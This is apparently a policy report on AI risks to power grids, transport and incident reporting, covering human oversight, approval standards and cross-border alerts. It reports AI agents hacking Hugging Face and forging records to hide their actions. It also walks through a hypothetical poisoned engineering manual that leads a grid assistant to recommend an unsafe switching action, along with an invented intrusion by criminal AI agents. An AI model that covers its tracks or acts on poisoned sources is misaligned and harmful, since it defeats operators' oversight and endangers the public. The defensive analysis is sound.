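| Advise | Recommends a setting, which an operator enters | Its recorded choices were sound, including on stormy days |
| Prepare | Drafts the command, which an operator releases | Operators catch deliberate errors planted in drills |
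| Act within limits | Adjusts the voltage itself, within a narrow band | A separate controller blocks every test command outside the band |

A language model should normally stop at the second stage because the agencies have doubts about its reliability. The last stage suits small, specialised models that engineers can test thoroughly.

Some actions are too fast for a person to approve individually. Protective equipment, for example, has to disconnect a faulty high-voltage line in about a tenth of a second. For these actions, people have to approve in advance the range in which the AI may act, and a conventional controller that the AI cannot alter should enforce that range.

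For slower actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which steps need approval. Otherwise an agent could treat its own switching command as routine. They also suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve high-stakes ones as well. A second agent adds much protection only if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If two agents each miss 5 percent of bad commands independently, both would miss only 0.25 percent, but if they share a model's blind spots, both could miss almost 5 percent.

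Every shift should have a named person as the approver. CISA and its partners also want logs to record an AI system's actions under its own identity. Investigators can then tell whether a person or the AI issued a command.

### Going back to manual operation

Operators should also decide in advance when to stop relying on the AI. For example, a utility could return to its older controller whenever the AI's voltage forecast is off by more than 3 percent for ten minutes. The utility would therefore need to keep the older controller after installing the AI.

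Manual operation is a slower fallback. If a utility has 60 unstaffed substations and eight crews, and each visit takes two hours including travel, the crews need about 15 hours to reach them all. Crews also need to know how to operate the equipment by hand. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose this skill, so the utility has to keep them in practice.

Stopping an AI system partway through an industrial process can be as dangerous as disconnecting a controller. This can make it unsafe to apply advice for office agents in a plant, such as the recommendation from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each process. One valve may need to close, another to open, and a third to return to its position before the AI took over.

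### A corrupted manual in the control room

Thapa and colleagues describe a realistic hypothetical case in which several of these safeguards matter. A grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that searches engineering manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks correct but is unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it.

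Suppose three power lines, each able to carry 130 megawatts, supply a city that needs 240. A storm has put one line out of service, so the other two carry 120 each. The assistant, relying on an altered manual, recommends switching off a second line for inspection. The last line would then have to carry 240 megawatts, almost twice its limit. Its protective equipment would disconnect it, and the city would lose power.

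| Step | Safeguard that could stop it | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An attacker alters a manual | Accept documents only from verified sources and compare them with stored copies | The attacker altered the manual at the vendor, before delivery |
| 2. The assistant looks up the altered page | Display the page's source and date, and any conflict with other documents | Every copy comes from the same corrupted source |
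| 3. The assistant recommends switching off the line | Simulate the action first, using live measurements | Staff skip the simulation to save time |
| 4. The operator accepts | Have a second person check the grid display independently | The second person reads only the assistant's summary |
| 5. The operator sends the command | Use an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe commands | The interlock's designers did not foresee this combination of outages |
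| 6. Other tools reuse the false information | Isolate the assistant and restore clean documents | Nobody knows which tools drew on the altered page |

The simulation at step 3 is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it relies on different evidence. It would show the overload whether an attacker or a typing error caused it, while checking where a document came from can't reveal a vendor's honest mistake. The simulation has to take the lines' limits from somewhere other than the assistant's documents, or the same corruption could affect both the simulation and the assistant.

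Automation bias weakens the safeguards that depend on people. If the document checks, the simulation, the operator and the second person each stopped 80 percent of bad recommendations, and their failures were unrelated, about 1 in 625 bad recommendations would get past all four. If the two people trusted the assistant so much that each stopped only 30 percent, about 1 in 51 would get through, even though the written procedure was the same.

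Explanations help only if staff can use them in an emergency. Thapa and colleagues want an AI assistant to show how uncertain it is, where its information came from, which limits an action would violate and what else the operator could do. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear. Trainers can measure how well this works by planting wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many the staff accept.

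### Staff who use AI without approval

Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without an employer's approval, appears to be common among infrastructure operators. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at all but one organisation reported unapproved use, and one participant estimated that it involved "close to 80 or 90%" of people. Staff mostly used public chatbots to write documents, research regulations and help with code, but some uploaded engineering drawings. At one organisation, data-leak monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

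The participants reported no major incidents and no unapproved agents. That is weaker evidence than their reports of widespread chatbot use, because managers can't see what people do on their own phones. Several said their most sensitive systems were well protected, or that the harm so far was slight. But some employees had built their own assistants to search company documents, and one manager said the organisation learned of these only when the employees wanted to share them.

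A homemade assistant of this kind would undermine the safeguards in the grid example. Nobody would have verified the manuals its maker copied into it, and nobody would know to isolate it after an incident. Without the document checks, two overly trusting people would let through about 1 in 10 bad recommendations.

Blocking public AI tools has mixed results. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked them early, but participants at other organisations warned that blocking pushes people onto personal devices, and that anyone can photograph a screen. Many organisations therefore provide an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, which reduces unapproved use without ending it. That policy is sensible for offices, but a control room can be stricter because it is small enough for a supervisor to enforce a ban on personal phones.

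### What the law requires of grid operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the power stations that supply it. The US federal energy regulator certified NERC for this role in 2006 under the Federal Power Act. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards are mandatory, and a violation can cost a US company more than $1 million a day. They cover areas including network access, staff training, patches and changes to important systems.

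According to *AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, NERC did not write its current standards with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. The standards require a grid operator to keep a record of the approved software on its more important systems and authorise any departure from it. This works for a program that changes four times a year, but a model that learns from each day's data may behave differently within a week even though the record still lists the same program. The safest solution is to freeze the model and test and approve each new version before using it, though the operator then loses some of the benefit of continuous learning.

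NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, NERC sees rapid growth in AI products at a time when the grid is becoming more complex. The white paper isn't binding, but NERC's existing standards require certified people to staff the control desks of the bulk power system, so a company can't simply hand those jobs to an AI agent.

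The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. Operators will have to monitor the systems, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee them.

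An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they won't cover every AI system at a utility. A tool that forecasts next month's electricity sales, for example, is not a safety component. The assistant in the grid example is harder to classify because it only gives advice, but bad advice could endanger people. If its vendor decides it falls outside the definition, the operator may get none of the records and tests the Act would otherwise require.

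For now, therefore, the most specific advice on AI in control systems is voluntary, and the binding American standards are not specific to AI.

### What a small utility can afford

The bulk-power standards largely leave out local distribution, the main business of many small utilities. These utilities mostly rely on voluntary guidance and have the fewest staff to carry it out.

To monitor its systems around the clock with one person on duty, a utility needs about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At $100,000 each, they would cost $500,000 a year, which is $1 per customer for a utility with 500,000 customers and $100 for one with 5,000. If 20 of the smaller utilities shared a team, the cost would fall to $5 per customer. But an intruder could use the shared team's systems to reach all 20 utilities, so the team should be able to receive data from them but not send commands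 back.

Keeping AI out of the control system is the cheapest option, and for many small utilities also the best. They can still use AI in the office, where an approved chatbot for 25 employees might cost $9,000 a year at $30 a month each. They should also find out which of their devices already contain AI, switch off the AI features they don't need, keep printed switching procedures and practise manual operation every year, all of which takes staff time but little money.

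Contracts are a bigger problem, because a town utility that buys three controllers can't make a large manufacturer disclose its AI components or add an off switch. Utilities have a better chance if they buy 300 as a group, and the terms they win could become standard for everyone.

### Data centres that drop off the grid

AI can also endanger the grid through the electricity it uses. Many data centres protect their computers from a dip in voltage by switching to batteries or generators. If many switch at once, the grid has more power than it needs, and its voltage and frequency rise. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a case from July 2024 that involved no attack. A fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centres' protective equipment, working as intended, to take about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid.

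On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about data centres and other large computing sites. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for these companies, including better models of how the sites behave, tests before they connect, fault recorders, and direct communication between the sites and grid control rooms. Companies had to answer up to 33 questions by 3 August, depending on their role, but they face no penalty for failing to take the actions. The new alert does not apply to the data centres themselves, although their settings determine when they disconnect. NERC is working to register computing sites that use 20 megawatts or more, which would let it set requirements for them directly.

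## Protecting aviation, rail, road and sea transport

Designers of transport systems have to decide in advance what takes over when an AI system fails, and how quickly, because a vehicle, unlike a power station, cannot always shut down where it is. A train can usually brake to a halt and a car can pull over, but an aircraft whose flight computer fails at 10,000 metres still has to land. Ships are also hard to stop. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power near Baltimore and hit a bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers.

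Vehicles also usually need approval before they enter service. An airline can't carry passengers in a type of aircraft that no regulator has certified, whereas a bank can start using an AI tool and answer to its supervisor later. Cars in the United States are an exception, because their makers certify them. Because vehicles cross borders, states have long written many of the technical rules together. The EU's AI Act largely leaves aircraft, trains, cars and ship equipment to these sector rules, so its high-risk duties apply to them only indirectly.

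### How a regulator would approve an AI function

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists runway incursion detection among the real uses that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is considering. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested questions to put to applicants. The table applies some of them to a hypothetical manufacturer that wants to install a camera system to warn pilots when another aircraft is on the runway ahead.

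| Area | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Where may crews use it, and where not? | Landings in clear daylight, never in fog |
| Hazard | What happens if it fails? | A missed aircraft leaves only the crew and the controller to notice it; a false alarm interrupts a safe landing |
| Evidence | Does the testing cover abnormal and rare conditions? | Images from many airports, including a grey aircraft on a wet runway at dusk |
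| Human role | Can the pilot realistically do what the design expects? | The pilot decides whether to abandon the landing |
| Monitoring | How will anyone notice that it has got worse? | The airline records every alert and reports every miss |

The regulator wants more evidence for functions whose failure would do more harm. Engineers grade each function by the worst effect of its failure and give it one of five assurance levels, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A camera that only gives warnings might be level C, because the crew and the controller are also watching. If a camera with the same neural network could steer the aircraft by itself, the function would be level A, because a wrong command near the ground could kill everyone on board.

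EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. An airliner lands at about 70 metres a second. If the camera spots an obstacle on the runway from 1,400 metres, the crew has 20 seconds to react and climb away. From 350 metres it has only 5 seconds, and the pilot's authority to decide is of very little use. As with the utility's pump warnings, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If one landing in 100,000 meets a blocked runway and the camera wrongly raises the alarm on one in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one.

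### Three billion hours without a failure

Regulators want catastrophic failures of a large airliner to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show this, because 95 percent confidence would require three billion hours without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5 percent, so T must be at least 3.0/r. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the equivalent rule that n trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

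The last column below assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Worst effect of failure | Level | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
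| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 days |

A single failure raises the level A requirement to about 4.7 billion hours of testing, and any change to the model restarts the count. Ten thousand simulators, each running at 100 times normal speed, would finish in about four months. But they would only show how the system behaves in the simulated world, and the dangerous cases may be the ones its designers didn't think of.

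### What regulators rely on instead

Regulators judge ordinary flight software by how the manufacturer built it, and don't demand three billion hours for it either. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each piece of software, trace every piece of code back to one of them, and test it as rigorously as the assurance level requires. They also design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic.

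Machine learning breaks that chain. A network may hold thousands of numerical weights that nobody can trace to a requirement, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency concludes that its existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems, though it expects its broader safety regulations to be adequate.

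One replacement is evidence that the training examples represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Another is mathematical proof. Researchers have proved ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation their method requires grows exponentially with the size of the network. A third approach is to surround the network with a simpler system that can overrule it, an aviation version of bounded deployment.

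Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such a system at the German Aerospace Center for two simplified collision-avoidance programs. Each program already had a huge table of the right advice for every combination of positions and speeds. They trained a small neural network to reproduce the table, checked its output against every entry, and put the correct advice for any it got wrong into a small backup table that overrides the network. Their best networks got at least 97 percent of entries right, and the backup table corrected the rest. The combined system took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

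This is a strong result for a narrow class of problems. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, not every position in between, and someone has to know the right answers already. There is no table of every possible photograph of a runway, so the camera needs a different kind of backup, such as radio signals from the other aircraft. A second neural network would be a poor substitute because it could make the same errors. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different developers.

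### What EASA and the FAA accept now

Neither agency has binding rules specific to AI, and both want to begin with less critical functions. EASA wrote in its March 2024 guidance that it would at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and that it would limit systems that learn without labelled examples to level D. EASA cites a lack of experience and of agreed ways to show compliance, but the limit also falls where testing becomes impractical. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional approval methods up to level C for a few functions, including reading runway signs.

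In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and in September the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses and for a second proposal to apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposal leaves generative AI for later.

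Large general-purpose models are therefore a long way from flying aircraft. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next guidance, covering advanced automation with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA would consider language models for specific jobs, with strict limits on how critical those jobs are, but believes no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence. Early uses are likely to be on the ground. The Lufthansa Group, for example, has told EASA that it is investigating a language-model assistant for troubleshooting. The FAA's roadmap classifies systems by whether they change in service, so a language model that stays fixed would count as "learned" AI. Its designer would still have to show that it does its job and that its failures are tolerable, which is very hard for a model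 that can answer almost anything.

Neither the FAA nor EASA currently has a process for approving systems that keep learning in service. The FAA treats them as a research topic that may need new regulations, because a system could learn something wrong after approval. A manufacturer may collect flight data and train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance. EASA also expects control over which version is flying, which raises the same problem as NERC's records of approved software.

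The most debatable idea in EASA's draft is credit for a "net safety benefit". According to the blog post, an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. The argument for this is that people can die when a demanding approval process delays a useful warning system. The benefit is hard to prove, though. Accidents are so rare that a manufacturer would probably have to count near misses instead, and a system that reduces common near misses could still introduce a rare cause of crashes.

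### Road, rail and sea rules

| Rules | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | A documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale | Adopted in June 2026; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU rail signalling rules | Approval before use, with very low failure rates | In force, but not written for machine learning |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) code for autonomous ships | A human master responsible for every ship, aboard or ashore | Nothing binding; a mandatory code is planned for 2032 |
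| IMO resolution on cyber risk | Companies include cyber risk in their safety management | Applied since 2021, with voluntary guidelines |

A UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They take effect the following January, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum adopted two instruments because countries approve cars in two ways. UN Regulation 185 suits Europe, Japan and others that approve a model before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own cars. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States all endorsed the Global Technical Regulation, according to a UN official in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules,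 praises China's role* (2026). It binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into its own law.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation as requiring manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. They then set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, points out that the drafters chose this over a single performance figure. A safety case can cover dangers that one figure would not show. But the manufacturer writes it, so a regulator needs staff who can find what it leaves out.

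Road regulators can learn much more from experience than aviation regulators can, because ordinary driving is far more dangerous than flying. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule of three, 250 million miles without a death would show with 95 percent confidence that an automated fleet has a lower death rate. Five thousand robotaxis driving 50,000 miles each would cover that distance in a year. The requirement to monitor vehicles in service is therefore one of the most valuable parts of the rules, provided that makers report honestly and regulators notice when an update changes the system.

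Older rules also need amending because they were written for vehicles with human drivers. By June 2026, expert groups had drafted 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A separate rule, UN Regulation 155, covers hacking and requires manufacturers to manage cyber risk throughout a vehicle's life. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

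An AI driver fits most naturally on railways, because modern signalling already supervises human drivers. The European Train Control System calculates how fast a train may go and brakes it if the driver goes faster. An AI driver could work within the same limits. The signalling has to meet a much stricter standard than the driver. For technical faults that could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the EU's common safety method uses the aviation figure of one failure in a billion operating hours. Since 2023 the EU's signalling specifications have included automatic driving, but with a driver in the cab. Cameras can't replace the signals, because a train at 160 kilometres an hour needs about a kilometre to stop and its cameras may not detect an obstacle until it is much closer.

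At sea, the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030. The interval lets flag states, which register ships and enforce the rules on them, gain experience with the voluntary code first, but it also means that for several years neighbouring states may approve crewless ships on different evidence. On cyber risk, the IMO has asked flag states by resolution to check that shipping companies address it in their safety management systems, but leaves the details to voluntary guidelines. The United States has gone further with a Coast Guard rule, in force since July 2025, that requires American-flagged ships and many port facilities to report cyber incidents and to submit security plans by July 2027.

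### When the systems around the vehicle fail

Attackers can ground aircraft by disabling the systems that airports use to process passengers. In September 2025, an attack that ENISA confirmed was ransomware hit check-in and boarding software from the American company Collins Aerospace, disrupting Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. Many airlines share this software at the same desks and gates, so a fault at one supplier affected all of them. Staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel half of one Monday's departures. Nobody has publicly shown that AI played a part.

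The aircraft were fit to fly throughout, which exposes a gap in the rules. Aviation authorities examine aircraft software in great detail because its failure could kill people, but they don't examine check-in software as closely. EASA's newer information security rules, which began applying to airports in October 2025 and airlines in February 2026, cover risks to flight safety, and a check-in failure usually isn't one. Airports therefore have to test their own fallback procedures. If 40 desks each take one minute per passenger with the software and three minutes by hand, losing the software cuts check-in from 2,400 passengers an hour to 800. The airport should know beforehand which flights it would cancel.

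Ports have a similar weakness. In November 2023 the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet to contain an intrusion. The disconnection itself stopped lorries from collecting containers for three days and left about 30,000 containers on the docks, though leaving the intruder connected might have been worse. There is no public evidence that AI was used in this attack either.

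Attackers can interfere with navigation signals using a radio transmitter, without any AI. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu, in Estonia, turned back because satellite navigation was unreliable, and the airline then suspended the route for a month. Tartu's landing procedure depended on satellite signals, whereas most larger airports had alternatives. Flights resumed after the airport introduced an approach that used ground-based equipment.

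Automated vehicles could worsen the old problem of false satellite positioning signals. A ship's officer who sees a lighthouse on the wrong side will doubt the satellite position, but an autonomous ship will detect the error only if its designers gave it radar or another independent source and programmed it to choose between them when they disagree. Approval tests should therefore include false position signals as well as missing ones, because a system that handles a lost signal safely may still follow a false one and run aground.

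## Reporting AI incidents and warning other countries

Banks, utilities and transport companies can prepare their own fallbacks, but an attacker who gets into one company has often found a way into others. The first victim therefore has to contain the attack and warn people at the same time, usually with a few night staff. The following case is invented.

A German bank and a German power company, both with American subsidiaries, let the same maintenance firm log in to their office networks. At 10 p.m. Frankfurt time on a Friday, a criminal group's AI agents get in through an old support page that the firm forgot to close.

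| Hours after the break-in | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents find passwords for the maintenance firm's customers | None, because nobody notices |
| 0.5 | They use one password to try 300 of the bank's servers | The bank's software disables the account and isolates 12 machines |
| 1 | A night analyst sees that they had already reached a server that prepares payments | The bank stops using that server and switches to a clean backup |
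| 3 | The bank judges the incident "major" under EU rules | It starts notifying authorities and calls the maintenance firm |
| 4 | The maintenance firm warns its other customers | The power company finds the same intruder in its German and American offices |
| 5 | Its logs show failed attempts to enter the control networks in both countries | It cuts the links between its offices and control rooms, and keeps the power on |
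| 9 | An American AI developer notices an account that the agents used for part of the work | It closes the account |

The most urgent job at both companies is to cut off the maintenance firm's access, along with every account the agents have used or created. The bank also has to protect its payments and backups, and the power company has to protect its control networks. Both should copy the records from infected machines before wiping them, because the authorities will soon ask what the intruder did.

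### Automatic containment

After half an hour, the bank's software acted without waiting for staff, as the FBI advises, because waiting can let the attack spread. If the agents double the number of machines they control every 10 minutes, and an analyst needs 40 minutes to check the alert and get permission to act, one infected machine becomes 16 in that time.

The software can also isolate machines by mistake. If it checks 20,000 machines a day and wrongly isolates one in 10,000, it makes two mistakes a day. That is tolerable for laptops, but if 50 of the machines run payments or a control room, the software will wrongly shut down one of those about twice a year. An attacker who knows the rules could also trigger them on purpose to make the company shut down its own service.

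People make the same mistake under pressure. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran dry during the five days before it restarted. Colonial had reason to fear that the intruders would reach the pipeline's controls, but the shutdown caused most of the public harm.

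A company can get most of the benefit of automatic containment by deciding beforehand what the software may do to each kind of machine.

| Target | What the software may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's account or laptop | Disable or isolate it | Restoring it |
| Supplier's remote access | Cut it off | Reopening it |
| Payment server | Block new connections and alert staff | Stopping payments |
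| Link between offices and control room | Cut it, if engineers have tested running without it | Reconnecting it |
| Industrial controller | Raise an alarm | Any change |

The software also needs a limit on how many machines it can isolate in an hour without human approval. Otherwise one faulty detection rule could disconnect every machine in the company.

### Who must be told, and by when

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers the power company. DORA, the EU's law for the financial sector, covers the bank instead. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is meant to cover both, alongside older rules for each industry. The laws' reporting periods begin at different moments, so the table gives each deadline in hours after the break-in.

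| Rule | Deadline | In this case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notice | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | Hour 7 | In force since January 2025 |
| DORA, fuller report | 72 hours after the first notice | Hour 79 at the latest | In force |
| NIS2, early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Hour 29 | In force through national laws |
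| NIS2, fuller notice | 72 hours after becoming aware | Hour 77 | In force through national laws |
| US bank regulators' rule | 36 hours after deciding that the incident is serious enough | Hour 39 | In force since 2022 |
| NERC standard | 1 hour for a successful break-in to important grid systems; end of the next day for an attempt | End of Saturday, US time | In force |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Hour 75 for the bank, 77 for the power company | Not binding until CISA's final rule takes effect |

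DORA and NIS2 also require a final report, due a month after the fuller one.

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its deadlines apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect, which people often overlook. CISA had to write the rule by October 2025, missed that date and set a new target of May 2026. A company should check whether the rule has taken effect before relying on the 72-hour deadline. Until it does, companies can report to CISA voluntarily.

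NIS2 also needs checking country by country, since each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 states that they had not finished. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

The earliest deadline in this case is 5 a.m. on Saturday. Under DORA, banks can't wait until Monday to send their first notice, as some smaller firms can. The bank will know very little at that hour. A useful first notice would state when the intrusion began, which services it affects, whether other countries may be affected and whom to call. The bank can report what it observed, such as 300 login attempts in two minutes, but it shouldn't guess whether AI was involved.

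By Tuesday morning the two companies will have sent at least six reports, and the people best able to write them are also fighting the intruder. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU portal, run by ENISA, that would pass one report to every authority entitled to it. That would save work in Europe, but companies would still have to file the American reports separately.

AI developers have much more time to report. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, and a criminal's use of a model to steal from a bank would probably not count. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report within two days if their model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,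 and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer that closed the account at hour 9 may therefore have no duty to tell anyone that weekend, even though it may have the best record of the agents' instructions.

### How a warning reaches the next victim

Banks and utilities also belong to information-sharing centres, which collect technical warnings from members and send them to the rest, often without naming the victim. These warnings can help protect other companies, which a report to a regulator does not do by itself. FS-ISAC runs this service for finance and E-ISAC for North American electricity. Members colour-code each warning to show how widely recipients may share it.

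The bank's warning to FS-ISAC could reach thousands of financial firms by morning, but not the power company, which belongs to a different information-sharing centre. The power company learned of the intruder only because the maintenance firm called it. If the maintenance firm's lawyers had taken 12 hours to approve that call instead of one, the agents would have had until hour 15 to look for a way into the control network.

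National response teams are supposed to bridge such gaps. Germany's team can alert companies in every sector and must warn other affected EU states when an incident crosses borders. All member states' teams also exchange information through a permanent network. To reach the United States, the German team would normally contact CISA. Police use separate channels because investigators want evidence, while response teams want to stop the attack.

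In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that Meserole heads, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from users, and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. When one member closes an abusive account, it can tell the others what to look for in case the attacker tries to open an account with them. The agreement covers only the members, all of them American, so it leaves out the developers of the Chinese models that attackers mostly used with ARTEX.

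### What holds warnings back

A company that describes a break-in to its systems may give evidence to customers who want to sue. Under NIS2, notifying an authority doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. A 2015 US law protects companies that follow its rules when sharing technical warnings, but Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it through temporary extensions. A lawyer who has to check whether the protection is still in force is likely to advise the company to wait before sharing. The oil and gas sector stopped passing on its findings when its protected forum closed.

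Contracts also delay warnings, though less visibly. A supplier that has promised never to name its customers can't tell one customer which others have been attacked. Companies can solve this in advance with a clause that permits urgent warnings that leave out customers' names.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI developers can tell one another that a particular account belongs to an attacker. Agreeing to delay their next models, or to refuse a whole class of customers, would be much riskier legally because such agreements limit competition.

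Governments hold back warnings too. An intelligence agency may know which servers an attacker uses because it has broken into one of them, and a public warning could reveal the break-in. Governments usually solve this by writing a second version of the warning without the secrets. A power company can block an address without knowing how the agency found it, but it may hesitate to disconnect a supplier because of a warning that includes no evidence.

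### The US–China incident channel

Sharing information about AI incidents is hardest between rival governments, and the United States and China make most of the leading models. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and forged records to hide what they had done.

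By early September, US officials wanted to talk with China about monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They had also floated the idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, well short of a treaty, and that the US side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. China's official account did not mention the proposal, but Bessent told an American broadcaster that both sides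 had agreed to an "incident line", according to the Phoenix TV report *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

China confirmed the agreement within the week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical official texts. Both governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote "in" November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

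Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text did not define an incident. The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the announcement, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

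China and the United States left the specifics for November because time had been very short, according to a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. This account appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, which is linked to Chinese state television. The commentary lists what remained to be settled: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens when a government fails to report.

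### What happened in November

On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would be used to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had announced a separate date for the talks.

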